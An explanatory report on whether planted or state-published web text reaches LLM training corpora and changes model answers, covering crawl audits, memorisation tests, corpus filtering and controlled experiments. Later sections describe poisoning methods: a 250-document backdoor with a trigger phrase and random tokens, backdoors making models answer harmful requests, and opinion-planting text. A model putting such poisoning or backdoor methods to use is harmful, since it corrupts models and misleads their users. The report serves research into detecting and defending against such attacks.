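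The project's supporters want to be serving crawlers a terabyte of this material a day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 250 billion tokens a day, which would equal the size of Olmo 3's entire pretraining mix in 24 days. But the target counts all text served, including pages that developers later discard, and a single crawler downloading the same material repeatedly could account for much of it. The project is also public, so developers can collect samples and train a filter to recognise them.

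Poison Fountain's supporters can reply that they don't need a terabyte. In an experiment Anthropic helped run, 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Caixin Global cites this research as a warning about GEO, although GEO sellers mostly rely on retrieval rather than training. The research is more relevant to Poison Fountain, which targets training, but producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a much narrower effect than getting worse at programming in general.

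The project's aim is also open to objection. If the faulty code did change a model, it would first harm the people who use that model to write software. Small developers have less money to spend on filtering, so they would probably suffer more than the large companies the project opposes. A model that writes worse code is not obviously less dangerous to humanity.

Poison Fountain's makers have said openly that they publish text to corrupt AI training, whereas analysts can only infer that intent for the Pravda network. Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain's text survived a developer's filters or changed a deployed model.

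## Tracing planted text into training corpora and model memory

Outsiders who can list a campaign's pages can check part of the evidence chain: whether a public crawl stored the pages, whether the pages passed the filters that some developers publish, and whether a model can reproduce them from memory. In April 2026, DFRLab did much of this in an audit of Common Crawl that covered the Pravda network and several other Russian and Chinese sources.

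### Listing the pages and looking them up

DFRLab took its list of Pravda pages from CheckFirst's dashboard and from the sitemap of the network's English site. Errors in such a list make every later step unreliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion documents from Common Crawl for 306 domains that he associated with the network, and reported almost 2 million matches for 2024. But he also reported about 880,000 for 2020, three years before the first Pravda site started publishing, and two-thirds of all his matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. His list probably included well-known Ukrainian and Slovak news outlets that have Pravda in their names but are unrelated to the network. He rated only 2.68 per cent of the matches as hardcore propaganda.

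An investigator with a sound list can query Common Crawl's index, which records the address of every stored page and where to find the copy. This takes much less work than searching the text itself, since the June 2026 crawl alone contained 2.10 billion pages and about 355 tebibytes of data, according to Common Crawl. A separate index, which *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses, lists how many of each site's addresses the crawler had on record and how many it fetched. The investigator can use it to tell whether the crawler took most of a site or only a small part.

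Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which make its pages easy for a crawler to find, and partly to Common Crawl's software, which probably gave the domain a higher priority. The site was growing much faster than the archived part. The count covers only one domain, so it could miss articles the crawler stored under the network's other addresses.

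The thousandfold increase started from almost nothing. Even if a single crawl the size of June 2026's had contained all 40,000 pages, they would have made up only about 0.002 per cent of it.

### Checking for an empty page

An entry in Common Crawl's index shows that the crawler received a response from the address, but that response may not contain the article. Many websites send a nearly empty page with JavaScript that then loads the text in the visitor's browser. The crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it stores only the nearly empty page.

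DFRLab found this problem with Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had indexed many of the group's websites, but the researchers opened several of the pages and found no article text, though others may contain some. The same sites carry paid press releases that load without JavaScript, and Common Crawl had stored those properly.

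An investigator can estimate how many Common Crawl pages contain an article by reading the plain text of a few hundred pages chosen at random. This is easy because Common Crawl publishes the extracted plain text of each crawl, along with the raw website responses and the metadata. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes these three forms as the starting point for many training corpora.

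### Checking published filters

Common Crawl deliberately leaves its archive uncurated, so model builders use filtered versions of it, as *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) explains. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* says there are more than 50 such datasets and that each developer filters differently. Anyone can search the public ones, such as FineWeb. A page in FineWeb has passed one documented set of filters, but other developers may have removed that page or kept ones that FineWeb lacks.

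DFRLab did not report this step, so its audit doesn't show how many of the 40,000 Pravda pages would survive filtering. Brandizzi searched a filtered dataset, Nvidia's Nemotron, and found 30 matches per million documents in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. He took this as a sign that filters struggle with subtle propaganda. But if many of the matches came from ordinary newspapers, a simpler explanation is that the filter kept them as it was supposed to.

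### Asking a model to continue the article

Outsiders cannot search the training corpus of a model such as Meta's Llama 3.1, but its weights are public. DFRLab gave the largest base version, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening sentence of an article to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The researchers chose a base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

A model is unlikely to produce a long exact match by guessing. Suppose a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly 70 per cent of the time, which is generous. It would get 50 words in a row right about once in 56 million attempts. For a standard copyright notice, where it might be right 95 per cent of the time, it would succeed about once in 13 attempts, so the test needs distinctive text.

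| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2023 | Text stored | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News (RRN), a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
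| Glassbridge news pages | Empty in every page checked | Not reproduced |
| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Nearly all too recent to test |

The RT result is strong evidence that the article's text was in Llama's training data, but not that the copy came from RT's own website or from Common Crawl. The source of the copy matters more for the CGTN press release, which advertised a documentary about the Iraq War. Companies pay to have press releases published on many sites at once, and DFRLab's illustration credits PR Newswire, a mainstream distributor. Llama may have learned the text there, in which case the Glassbridge sites made no difference.

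Llama could also supply the phone numbers of some Glassbridge-linked firms. A model can't guess a phone number, but it could have learned one from a business directory.

### What it means if the model can't continue

DFRLab concluded from the RRN result that a model doesn't necessarily learn text archived in Common Crawl. That is right in general, but the test can't show whether RRN's pages were missing from Llama's corpus or were included but not memorised.

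*TildeOpen LLM* describes a test by Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, on 965 documents known to be in its model's training data. The developers gave the model the first half of each document and compared its continuation with the real second half. Only 51 continuations were similar enough to examine further, and 42 of those were parallel translations, computer code or mathematics, where some overlap is likely anyway. The clearest case in ordinary prose was an Estonian medical text that had appeared in the training data at least five times. Anyone using this test to check whether the 965 documents were in the corpus would have missed nearly all of them.

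Llama 3.1 405B has more than 13 times as many weights as Tilde's model, and larger models generally memorise more, so it may miss fewer texts. But how often a text is repeated probably matters for both models. RRN's 10,000 pages could each have been archived once or twice, whereas Common Crawl stored the same RT article at least 17 times.

State-media articles are often repeated even in filtered data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 79 million English state-media articles in FineWeb, but only 21 million distinct web addresses. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on more thoroughly deduplicated text performed worse. The dataset includes five crawls from 2023, so a corpus built this way could have kept up to five copies of the RT article.

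DFRLab doesn't say how many RRN articles it tried, how many prompts it used for each, or how many other RT articles failed. A better test would choose the articles at random before prompting and report every attempt. It would also include similar articles published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised those, so close matches would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

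### Why the Pravda question remains open

Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff is December 2023. Nearly a year later, Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English Pravda site, so the model could have learned almost nothing from the site. If it failed to reproduce the rest of a Pravda article from 2025, that would show only that the article was too new to be in its training data.

A small test might have been possible with older material. The five original sites published over 150,000 articles in the summer of 2023, and Common Crawl may have stored some of them in time. DFRLab does not report testing any of them. A full test would need a large base model trained on crawls from 2025. Researchers could also check directly whether the pages were there by searching the corpus of a fully open model from that period.

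Even if a model successfully continued an article from the Pravda network, it might have learned the text elsewhere, because the network's sites copy their articles from RT, TASS and Telegram. The network's translation mistakes would be better evidence. If a model reproduced a French article in which the minister Catherine Colonna becomes "The Column", it would very probably have learned the text from the network or from somebody who had copied it.

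### Whether training data is "already compromised"

DFRLab's claim that "LLM training data has already been compromised" is true if it means that at least one model's training data included state propaganda. The RT article spread a false story, and Llama had almost certainly been trained on it. This is unsurprising given how much state media large web corpora contain. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets in the English part of FineWeb, although that figure counts many articles more than once.

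The audit does not show that anyone successfully poisoned a model. RT publishes for human readers, and there is no sign that it wrote this article for AI systems, so the article is bad data by the definition used here. The audit's evidence about Pravda, the campaign people suspect of targeting models, covers only the crawl.

The researchers also did not test whether the RT article changed Llama's answers about biolabs. A model that can reproduce a false article may also have learned from many articles that refute it, and could still answer correctly when asked.

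DFRLab also predicts that the growing number of Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible, but the English pages mostly repeat what Russian state media have already published, and FineWeb has about 200 times as many Russian state-media pages as Common Crawl had English Pravda pages. Pravda could matter more for recent events, which older pages don't cover, and in languages with little other text.

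The audit exaggerates when it calls a successful attack on training a "permanent compromise" that only a full retraining can fix. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect of planted text in their small models. Developers also replace their models regularly, and they can leave the planted pages out of the next corpus if somebody has identified them.

### How much state media survives filtering

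Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for articles from every outlet they could match to a database of state media. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. All of them had already passed the corpora's published filters.

The database rates how much control a government has over each outlet. The researchers grouped the ratings into "controlled" outlets, such as RT, and "independent" ones, such as the BBC. Among English state-media pages, the controlled share rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. In the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages.

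The 93 per cent figure invites the conclusion that authoritarian governments have flooded the web. The approximate page counts, calculated from the paper's percentages, suggest something else:

| English FineWeb | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| Controlled state media | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Independent state media | 470,000 | 21,000 |

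Between these two crawls, the number of controlled pages rose by about a sixth, while the number of independent pages fell by more than 95 per cent. The number of controlled pages had more than doubled in late 2016, but it didn't stay that high. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change that began in 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, mainly because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

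A separate study, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), supports this explanation. It compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Of the sites that had such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation ones. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites disallowing at least one AI crawler had risen from 23 per cent in September 2023, which fits the timing of the fall in independent pages.

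The study doesn't look at state broadcasters separately, and some of the difference may be due to size, since popular sites have more staff to manage crawlers. But it suggests that when publishers protect their work from AI companies, they also leave propaganda with less competition in public corpora. Developers may be able to make up the loss if they can pay for licensed news, but not if they depend on Common Crawl.

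"Controlled" does not mean false. In 2025, the database reclassified the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. As a result, the US accounts for about 9.2 million controlled English pages, more than Russia. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

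State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. In Uyghur they supply 17.8 per cent of all web pages in FineWeb-2, and at least 58.5 per cent of these state-media pages come from controlled outlets. Those outlets may not all be Beijing's, because US-funded Radio Free Asia, which now also counts as controlled, has long published in Uyghur. In Belarusian the state-media share is 7.8 per cent, again mostly from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk has a similar share, 7.7 per cent, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

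The researchers did not calculate how much of the *news* in these corpora comes from state media, which would be a better guide to its influence on political questions. Their figures also show only what text was available for training, not whether it changes a model. The same limit applies to the Chinese state-scripted text found in CulturaX, another filtered corpus.

### State media as search results

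Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model retrieves state media, using 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They asked the questions in English and in the claimants' languages, and gave each model the closest matching articles from WorldStateMedia. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and a small version of Llama 3.1, all old by 2026.

The researchers measured accuracy by whether the English answer agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. Retrieving state media lowered it in eight of 16, improved it in two and made little difference in the other six.

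They also measured whether a model favoured different countries in different languages. Let C be how often it agreed with Wikipedia when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N the average for the other claimants' languages. Then:

gap = (C − N) / N

If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, the gap is 100 per cent. The gap exceeded 100 per cent for Command-R and Llama when they could retrieve only English-language articles from the outlets of the country whose language the question was in. Articles from the same country in its own language caused less divergence. Articles written for foreigners may be more one-sided, or English text may sway the models more easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

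When the researchers instead gave each model propaganda articles from all the claimants, its answers became more consistent across languages but not more accurate, since their agreement with Wikipedia was at its lowest.

These results show that retrieved state media can change a model's answer, whereas the completion test cannot show that training on state media does. But the models could retrieve only state media. A normal search would also return newspapers, reference works and government pages, so the effect on ordinary users is probably smaller, except where few other sources exist. The supply of state media can also be uneven. The researchers' sample had 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, across all subjects.

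### Excluding propaganda from a corpus

Blocking domains can still leave propaganda in a training corpus. For TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, Tilde used blocklists that included the Pravda network and sites restricted by the EU and Latvia's media regulator. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that Tilde still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. Tilde then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

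The developers argued that Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on these subjects, so Russian web pages give a distorted picture of what Russians think. That is a fair reason for treating the language differently, but deleting whole topics also removes independent Russian journalism and exiles' criticism of the war. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost some public discussion on forums and that some propaganda probably remains. They didn't train a second model without the filters or test the finished one for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filtering changed the model's answers.

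Blocking domains also requires updating the blocklist. NewsGuard, quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, called this "whack-a-mole" because the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses.

A larger problem is that the same claims also appear on sites that nobody would block. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected search results for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Human coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 supported the narrative. A blocklist combined from four public sources caught only 35 per cent of those 388, and only 43 per cent of the pages it flagged supported the narrative.

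Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69 per cent were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had rebounded on Europe. The writer may have believed it. A developer who only wants to remove a campaign's own pages has no reason to remove that commentary, and a good blocklist may work well for that, but it will not keep the campaign's claims out of the corpus.

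The researchers also had language models read each page. The best, GPT-5.4, found 69 per cent of the supporting pages, and 73 per cent of its flags were correct. This is much better than the blocklist, but a larger share of the flags would be wrong in a corpus where supporting pages are rarer. In the sample, the model wrongly flagged about 5.5 per cent of the pages that didn't support a narrative. If a corpus had 10,000 pages on these subjects and 200 of them supported a narrative, the same error rates would lead the model to flag 138 of the 200 and about 540 others, so about four in five of the pages it removed would be false positives.

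The figures come from search results collected in January 2024, not from a training corpus, and the researchers worded about half of the queries to favour the propaganda. The coders often disagreed about whether a page supported a narrative or only described it. Smaller language models also confused the two and tended to flag any page that discussed the subject. A filter with that fault would also delete fact-checks, leaving a model trained on the remaining pages with fewer corrections to learn from.

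## Testing whether training text changes what models say

Filtering propaganda out of a corpus protects users only if the propaganda would otherwise have changed the model's answers. The ideal test is to train and post-train two models identically, except that only one is trained on the suspect text, and then ask both the same questions.

A careful test requires training several models with the text in question and several without it. Training starts from random numbers, so even models trained on the same corpus differ a little, and the researcher has to measure how much. The result also depends on what is removed. If a developer removes the Pravda network's pages but leaves the RT and TASS articles they copy, the comparison measures what the network added, not the effect of Russian propaganda as a whole.

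Outsiders can't run this experiment on ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have the corpus or the training program. The developer could, but repeating a full training run to test one suspect publisher would be extremely expensive.

Researchers therefore train small models themselves or look for indirect signs in commercial ones. Waight, Yang and colleagues did both in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. The paper contains six studies, five of them about China. The team accepts that each result has other possible explanations, but argues that state control of the media best explains all six.

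### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from filtered Common Crawl pages, for wording that matched two collections of Chinese news. One collection contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

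Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. When no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure they used comes to:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

The threshold was 0.2, so a web page and an article with 400 sequences each would need 80 in common to reach it. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95 per cent.

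About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents in Chinese matched, or 1.64 per cent. The share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, and was close to the average among documents about football or the weather. A propaganda department that concentrates on politics would produce that pattern, whereas chance overlap would not.

Waight and colleagues also say that matches were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio identifies matches by their wording but Wikipedia pages by their web addresses, so it misses Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is the fairer figure.

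Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of state outlets would miss most of this text. The ten domains with the most matches include a site for reading novels and a machine manufacturer's site. Most matching pages share passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese web.

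The study shows that large amounts of state-scripted wording can pass a corpus's filters. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on CulturaX, or that the wording affects a model trained on it.

### Completing official phrases

To test whether commercial models had been trained on such text, the researchers picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the official articles and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

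This test is better than DFRLab's attempt to make Llama continue an RT article, because it used a fixed list of phrases and a comparison group. The researchers also addressed the objection that stock phrases are easy to guess. In their data, 44 per cent of the ordinary openings had only one known continuation, compared with about 6 per cent of the official ones. The official phrases should therefore have been harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often.

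The standard for a match was fairly lenient. A continuation counted if changing less than about 40 per cent of its characters would turn it into the real ending. For example, one official phrase praised China as a model for countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence, and a continuation about countries that want to develop while keeping their own culture counted as a match. Human labels on a sample of continuations supported the threshold, but some of the "memorised" phrases are closer to paraphrases.

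The 3 to 10 per cent range suggests that the models' training data very probably contained official wording, which a model could have picked up from a party newspaper or a machine manufacturer's website. The range does not measure the share of Chinese state media that the models have memorised, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that are repeated often.

### Training Llama on scripted news

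The third study comes closest to the ideal experiment. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies of it different extra training:

- news articles scripted by the Chinese government
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the pages that resembled official text

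The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 documents and saved a version after every 6,400. They gave every version and the original model the same short post-training in English. They then asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each version's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The unscripted news and the ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

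The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful part. If the model trained on scripted articles had been compared only with the original model, the change might have come from training on more Chinese text, or on any Chinese news about the same events. The difference between the results for scripted and unscripted news suggests that the scripts themselves had an effect.

The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers all became very slightly more favourable would score 100 per cent. Some of the changes were large, though. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

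The pattern is less clear in another published example, where the four models were asked whether Chinese local elections were fair. The model trained on unscripted state news gave the most critical answer, and the one trained on ordinary web pages praised China's "multi-party system", which doesn't exist. Even in a controlled experiment, a single answer is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

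It's harder to say what the result means for commercial models. About one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched official text, but Llama's extra training in this part of the experiment consisted entirely of such text. The scripted articles also came immediately before post-training, and models tend to retain recent material better. The researchers trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model to save computing power. Their reported error margins cover variation between questions, but not between repeated training runs.

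Repeating the experiment on a small version of Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusions. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese reduced the effect of the scripted articles. This is a reason for caution in applying the results to commercial assistants, which go through far more post-training than these models did.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra training affected Llama's answers most in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from official Chinese text, their answers should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

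The researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries, each in Chinese and in another language. The answers were translated into the same language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for questions about other countries, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

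This shows that GPT-3.5 is not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. But the 52.8 per cent is an average of questions where most assistants preferred the answer from the Chinese prompt and questions where most preferred the one from the English prompt. The language of the question evidently affects answers about other countries too, but not in a consistent direction.

Waight and colleagues then ran a similar test on four models with another model as the judge:

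| Model | Questions about China where the Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the two OpenAI models, and Claude Opus judged the two from Anthropic. A judge might share the political leanings of the model it is judging, or be judging its own answers. Either would matter less here than in a comparison of different companies' models, because both answers in each pair came from the same model. The researchers also used human labels to correct for the judges' errors, and the results barely changed.

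Differences in what people write are harder to rule out. Chinese speakers may describe their own country more warmly than foreigners do, without the state telling them to. Censorship may also have removed critical pages before a crawler could store them, which would be state influence, but of a different kind from the scripted news in the Llama experiment. Post-training could also differ between languages.

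The answers about Russia and North Korea are some evidence that patriotism isn't the whole explanation. The judges found the answers to Chinese prompts more favourable to these governments between 53.5 and 77.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model and country. Chinese patriots have no obvious reason to praise North Korea. Friendly coverage in Chinese state media could explain the result, although some Chinese writers may sincerely sympathise with Russia.

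As a benchmark, the researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, whose developer must follow Chinese regulations. DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99 per cent of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. A government can probably influence a model's answers more by regulating the developer than by influencing only the training text.

The earlier test questions were rather artificial, such as whether a leader was a dictator. The fifth study used questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

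So the difference doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of wording. The study can't be used to estimate how many users the difference affects, because the ChatGPT questions came from people who had agreed to share their chats in return for free access. In a sample of their Chinese-language political requests, half were for text such as school essays and work documents, while 30 per cent were for opinions or information. Slanted wording could therefore reach people who never asked the chatbot for an opinion on China.

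### The audit of 37 countries

The last study tested whether the pattern holds beyond China. It covered 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so other governments have little influence on what people write in it. Neither China nor Russia is among the 37.

The researchers asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers tended to be more favorable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were less favorable.

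This is a correlation across 37 countries that differ in many other ways. For example, countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, and a model trained on little text in a language might produce polite generalities in it. If that were the explanation, answers in Turkmen should be polite about the United States too. The researchers therefore asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern disappeared.

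These extra questions can't rule out a real difference in how people write about their own government. In a country without a free press, some people support the government and others are afraid to criticise it. Support or fear could make the text more favourable even if no newspaper printed scripted articles.

Waight and colleagues also looked at vaccination schedules, a topic unrelated to propaganda. Their results suggest that health authorities' published advice, like state media, influences models' answers, and again does so more strongly when a language is spoken mainly in one country.

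### The same tests on 2026 models

The paper's main tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on current models for a companion website. The newer models complete both official and ordinary phrases much more often than the older ones. All of them still give more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was strongly correlated with more favourable answers in the national language (−0.89).

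The results suggest that the difference between languages remains after two years of development. The rise in completed phrases doesn't necessarily mean developers now use more state media, since larger models generally memorise more of all their training text. The website includes no repeat of the Llama experiment on a current model, so the evidence of cause and effect still comes from small, older models.

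### Influence without a campaign

The researchers believe that the influence they found has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The dates support this view, since the scripted articles appeared in Chinese newspapers between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. The articles were meant for Chinese readers, and by the definition used here they are bad data rather than poisoning.

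News coverage can blur the distinction between influencing a model and intending to manipulate it. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) correctly reports that the researchers did not see the influence as a direct effort at manipulation. But it introduces their findings with a comment by Sadeghi, co-author of the NewsGuard audit, that state-backed outlets often publish mainly to infect AI models. None of the six studies tested whether outlets publish for that purpose.

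The studies show that published text can change a model's answers when it is included in training data, at least in small models and probably in commercial ones. They don't show that the Pravda network or any other covert campaign has succeeded in doing this. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

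The Chinese state meets most of these conditions. The Pravda network's English edition publishes a lot of repetitive text, but it competes with more text than it would in any other language. Its archived pages would have made up about 0.002 per cent of a single large crawl, compared with 1.64 per cent for official wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for a raw crawl in all languages and the second is for a filtered corpus in Chinese alone.

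### The 250-document experiment

However, even a small share of the text can still do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned models with only 250 documents. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

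The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They varied the number of planted documents and trained each combination three times from different random starting points. The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100.

Before this, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. The attack still worked on the larger models, although they saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

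The experiment is also unusually clean because the researchers compared each model with itself, giving it the same opening with and without the trigger and measuring the difference. A test for a changed belief has no trigger to remove, so it needs a second model that was not trained on the planted text.

### Why 250 articles may not change a belief

Gibberish followed the trigger everywhere it appeared in the training data, so a few hundred examples were enough to teach the model the connection. A political claim, by contrast, usually appears in many other documents, some of which contradict it.

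If 250 planted articles compete with 1,000 accurate ones about the same event, they make up 20 per cent of the coverage. If the developer uses a corpus 20 times as large and the accurate coverage grows in proportion, the planted share falls to about 1.2 per cent. But there are no accurate articles about an unused trigger phrase, however large the corpus gets. This could be why the number of planted documents mattered so much more than their share of the corpus, although the experiment did not test competing text.

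A claim about a subject nobody else has written about should therefore be easier to plant. The silver mine that Zhemao invented on Chinese Wikipedia would be a better target than the causes of the war in Ukraine. Even then, the model would have to learn to repeat the claim in response to many different questions, which is harder than learning to produce random tokens after one fixed phrase.

Souly and colleagues also taught one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and others to answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The number of planted examples again largely determined the result. But these were backdoors too, and the researchers say more complex behaviour may need more data.

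The researchers put the planted documents directly into the training data, bypassing the crawl and the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated that someone planting text through web page comments would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of text that makes a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Producing gibberish, which seems to be the easiest behaviour to implant, may therefore also be the easiest to filter out.

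Souly and colleagues did not find out whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. They say they have not demonstrated a successful attack from beginning to end.

Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't assume planted text is harmless just because it makes up less than a hundred-thousandth of the corpus. The effect depends on what the text is meant to teach the model and what else the training data contains on that subject.

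### Planting opinions and false facts

Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival companies is closer to what a propagandist or an advertiser would want. They also trained a clean model of every size, which gave them a comparison that the commercial audits lack. The clean models leaned slightly towards the company that the attacker would have favoured, preferring it between 51 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on size and stage of training. Without the clean models, some of that preference would have looked like an effect of poisoning.

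The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this preference in the largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights.

| Planted share of training tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest share was enough to shift an opinion in a base model. It comes to about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Planting a hundred times as much text barely changed the effect that remained after post-training. That effect is also smaller than the differences among the clean models, so it may be partly noise.

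The planted text in this table imitated a conversation with a chatbot, which a filter could easily recognise. When the researchers removed the labels marking who was speaking, the largest model's preference before post-training rose by about as much as it had with them, but no effect remained after post-training.

The choice between two car makers is also an easy target. The clean models showed hardly any preference, and the corpus probably contained few pages arguing that one company was better than the other in every respect. Changing a model's answer about a well-documented fact, by contrast, means overcoming what it has already learned.

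Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested the harder case of models that already knew the right answers. They further trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. When 10 per cent of the training statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false.

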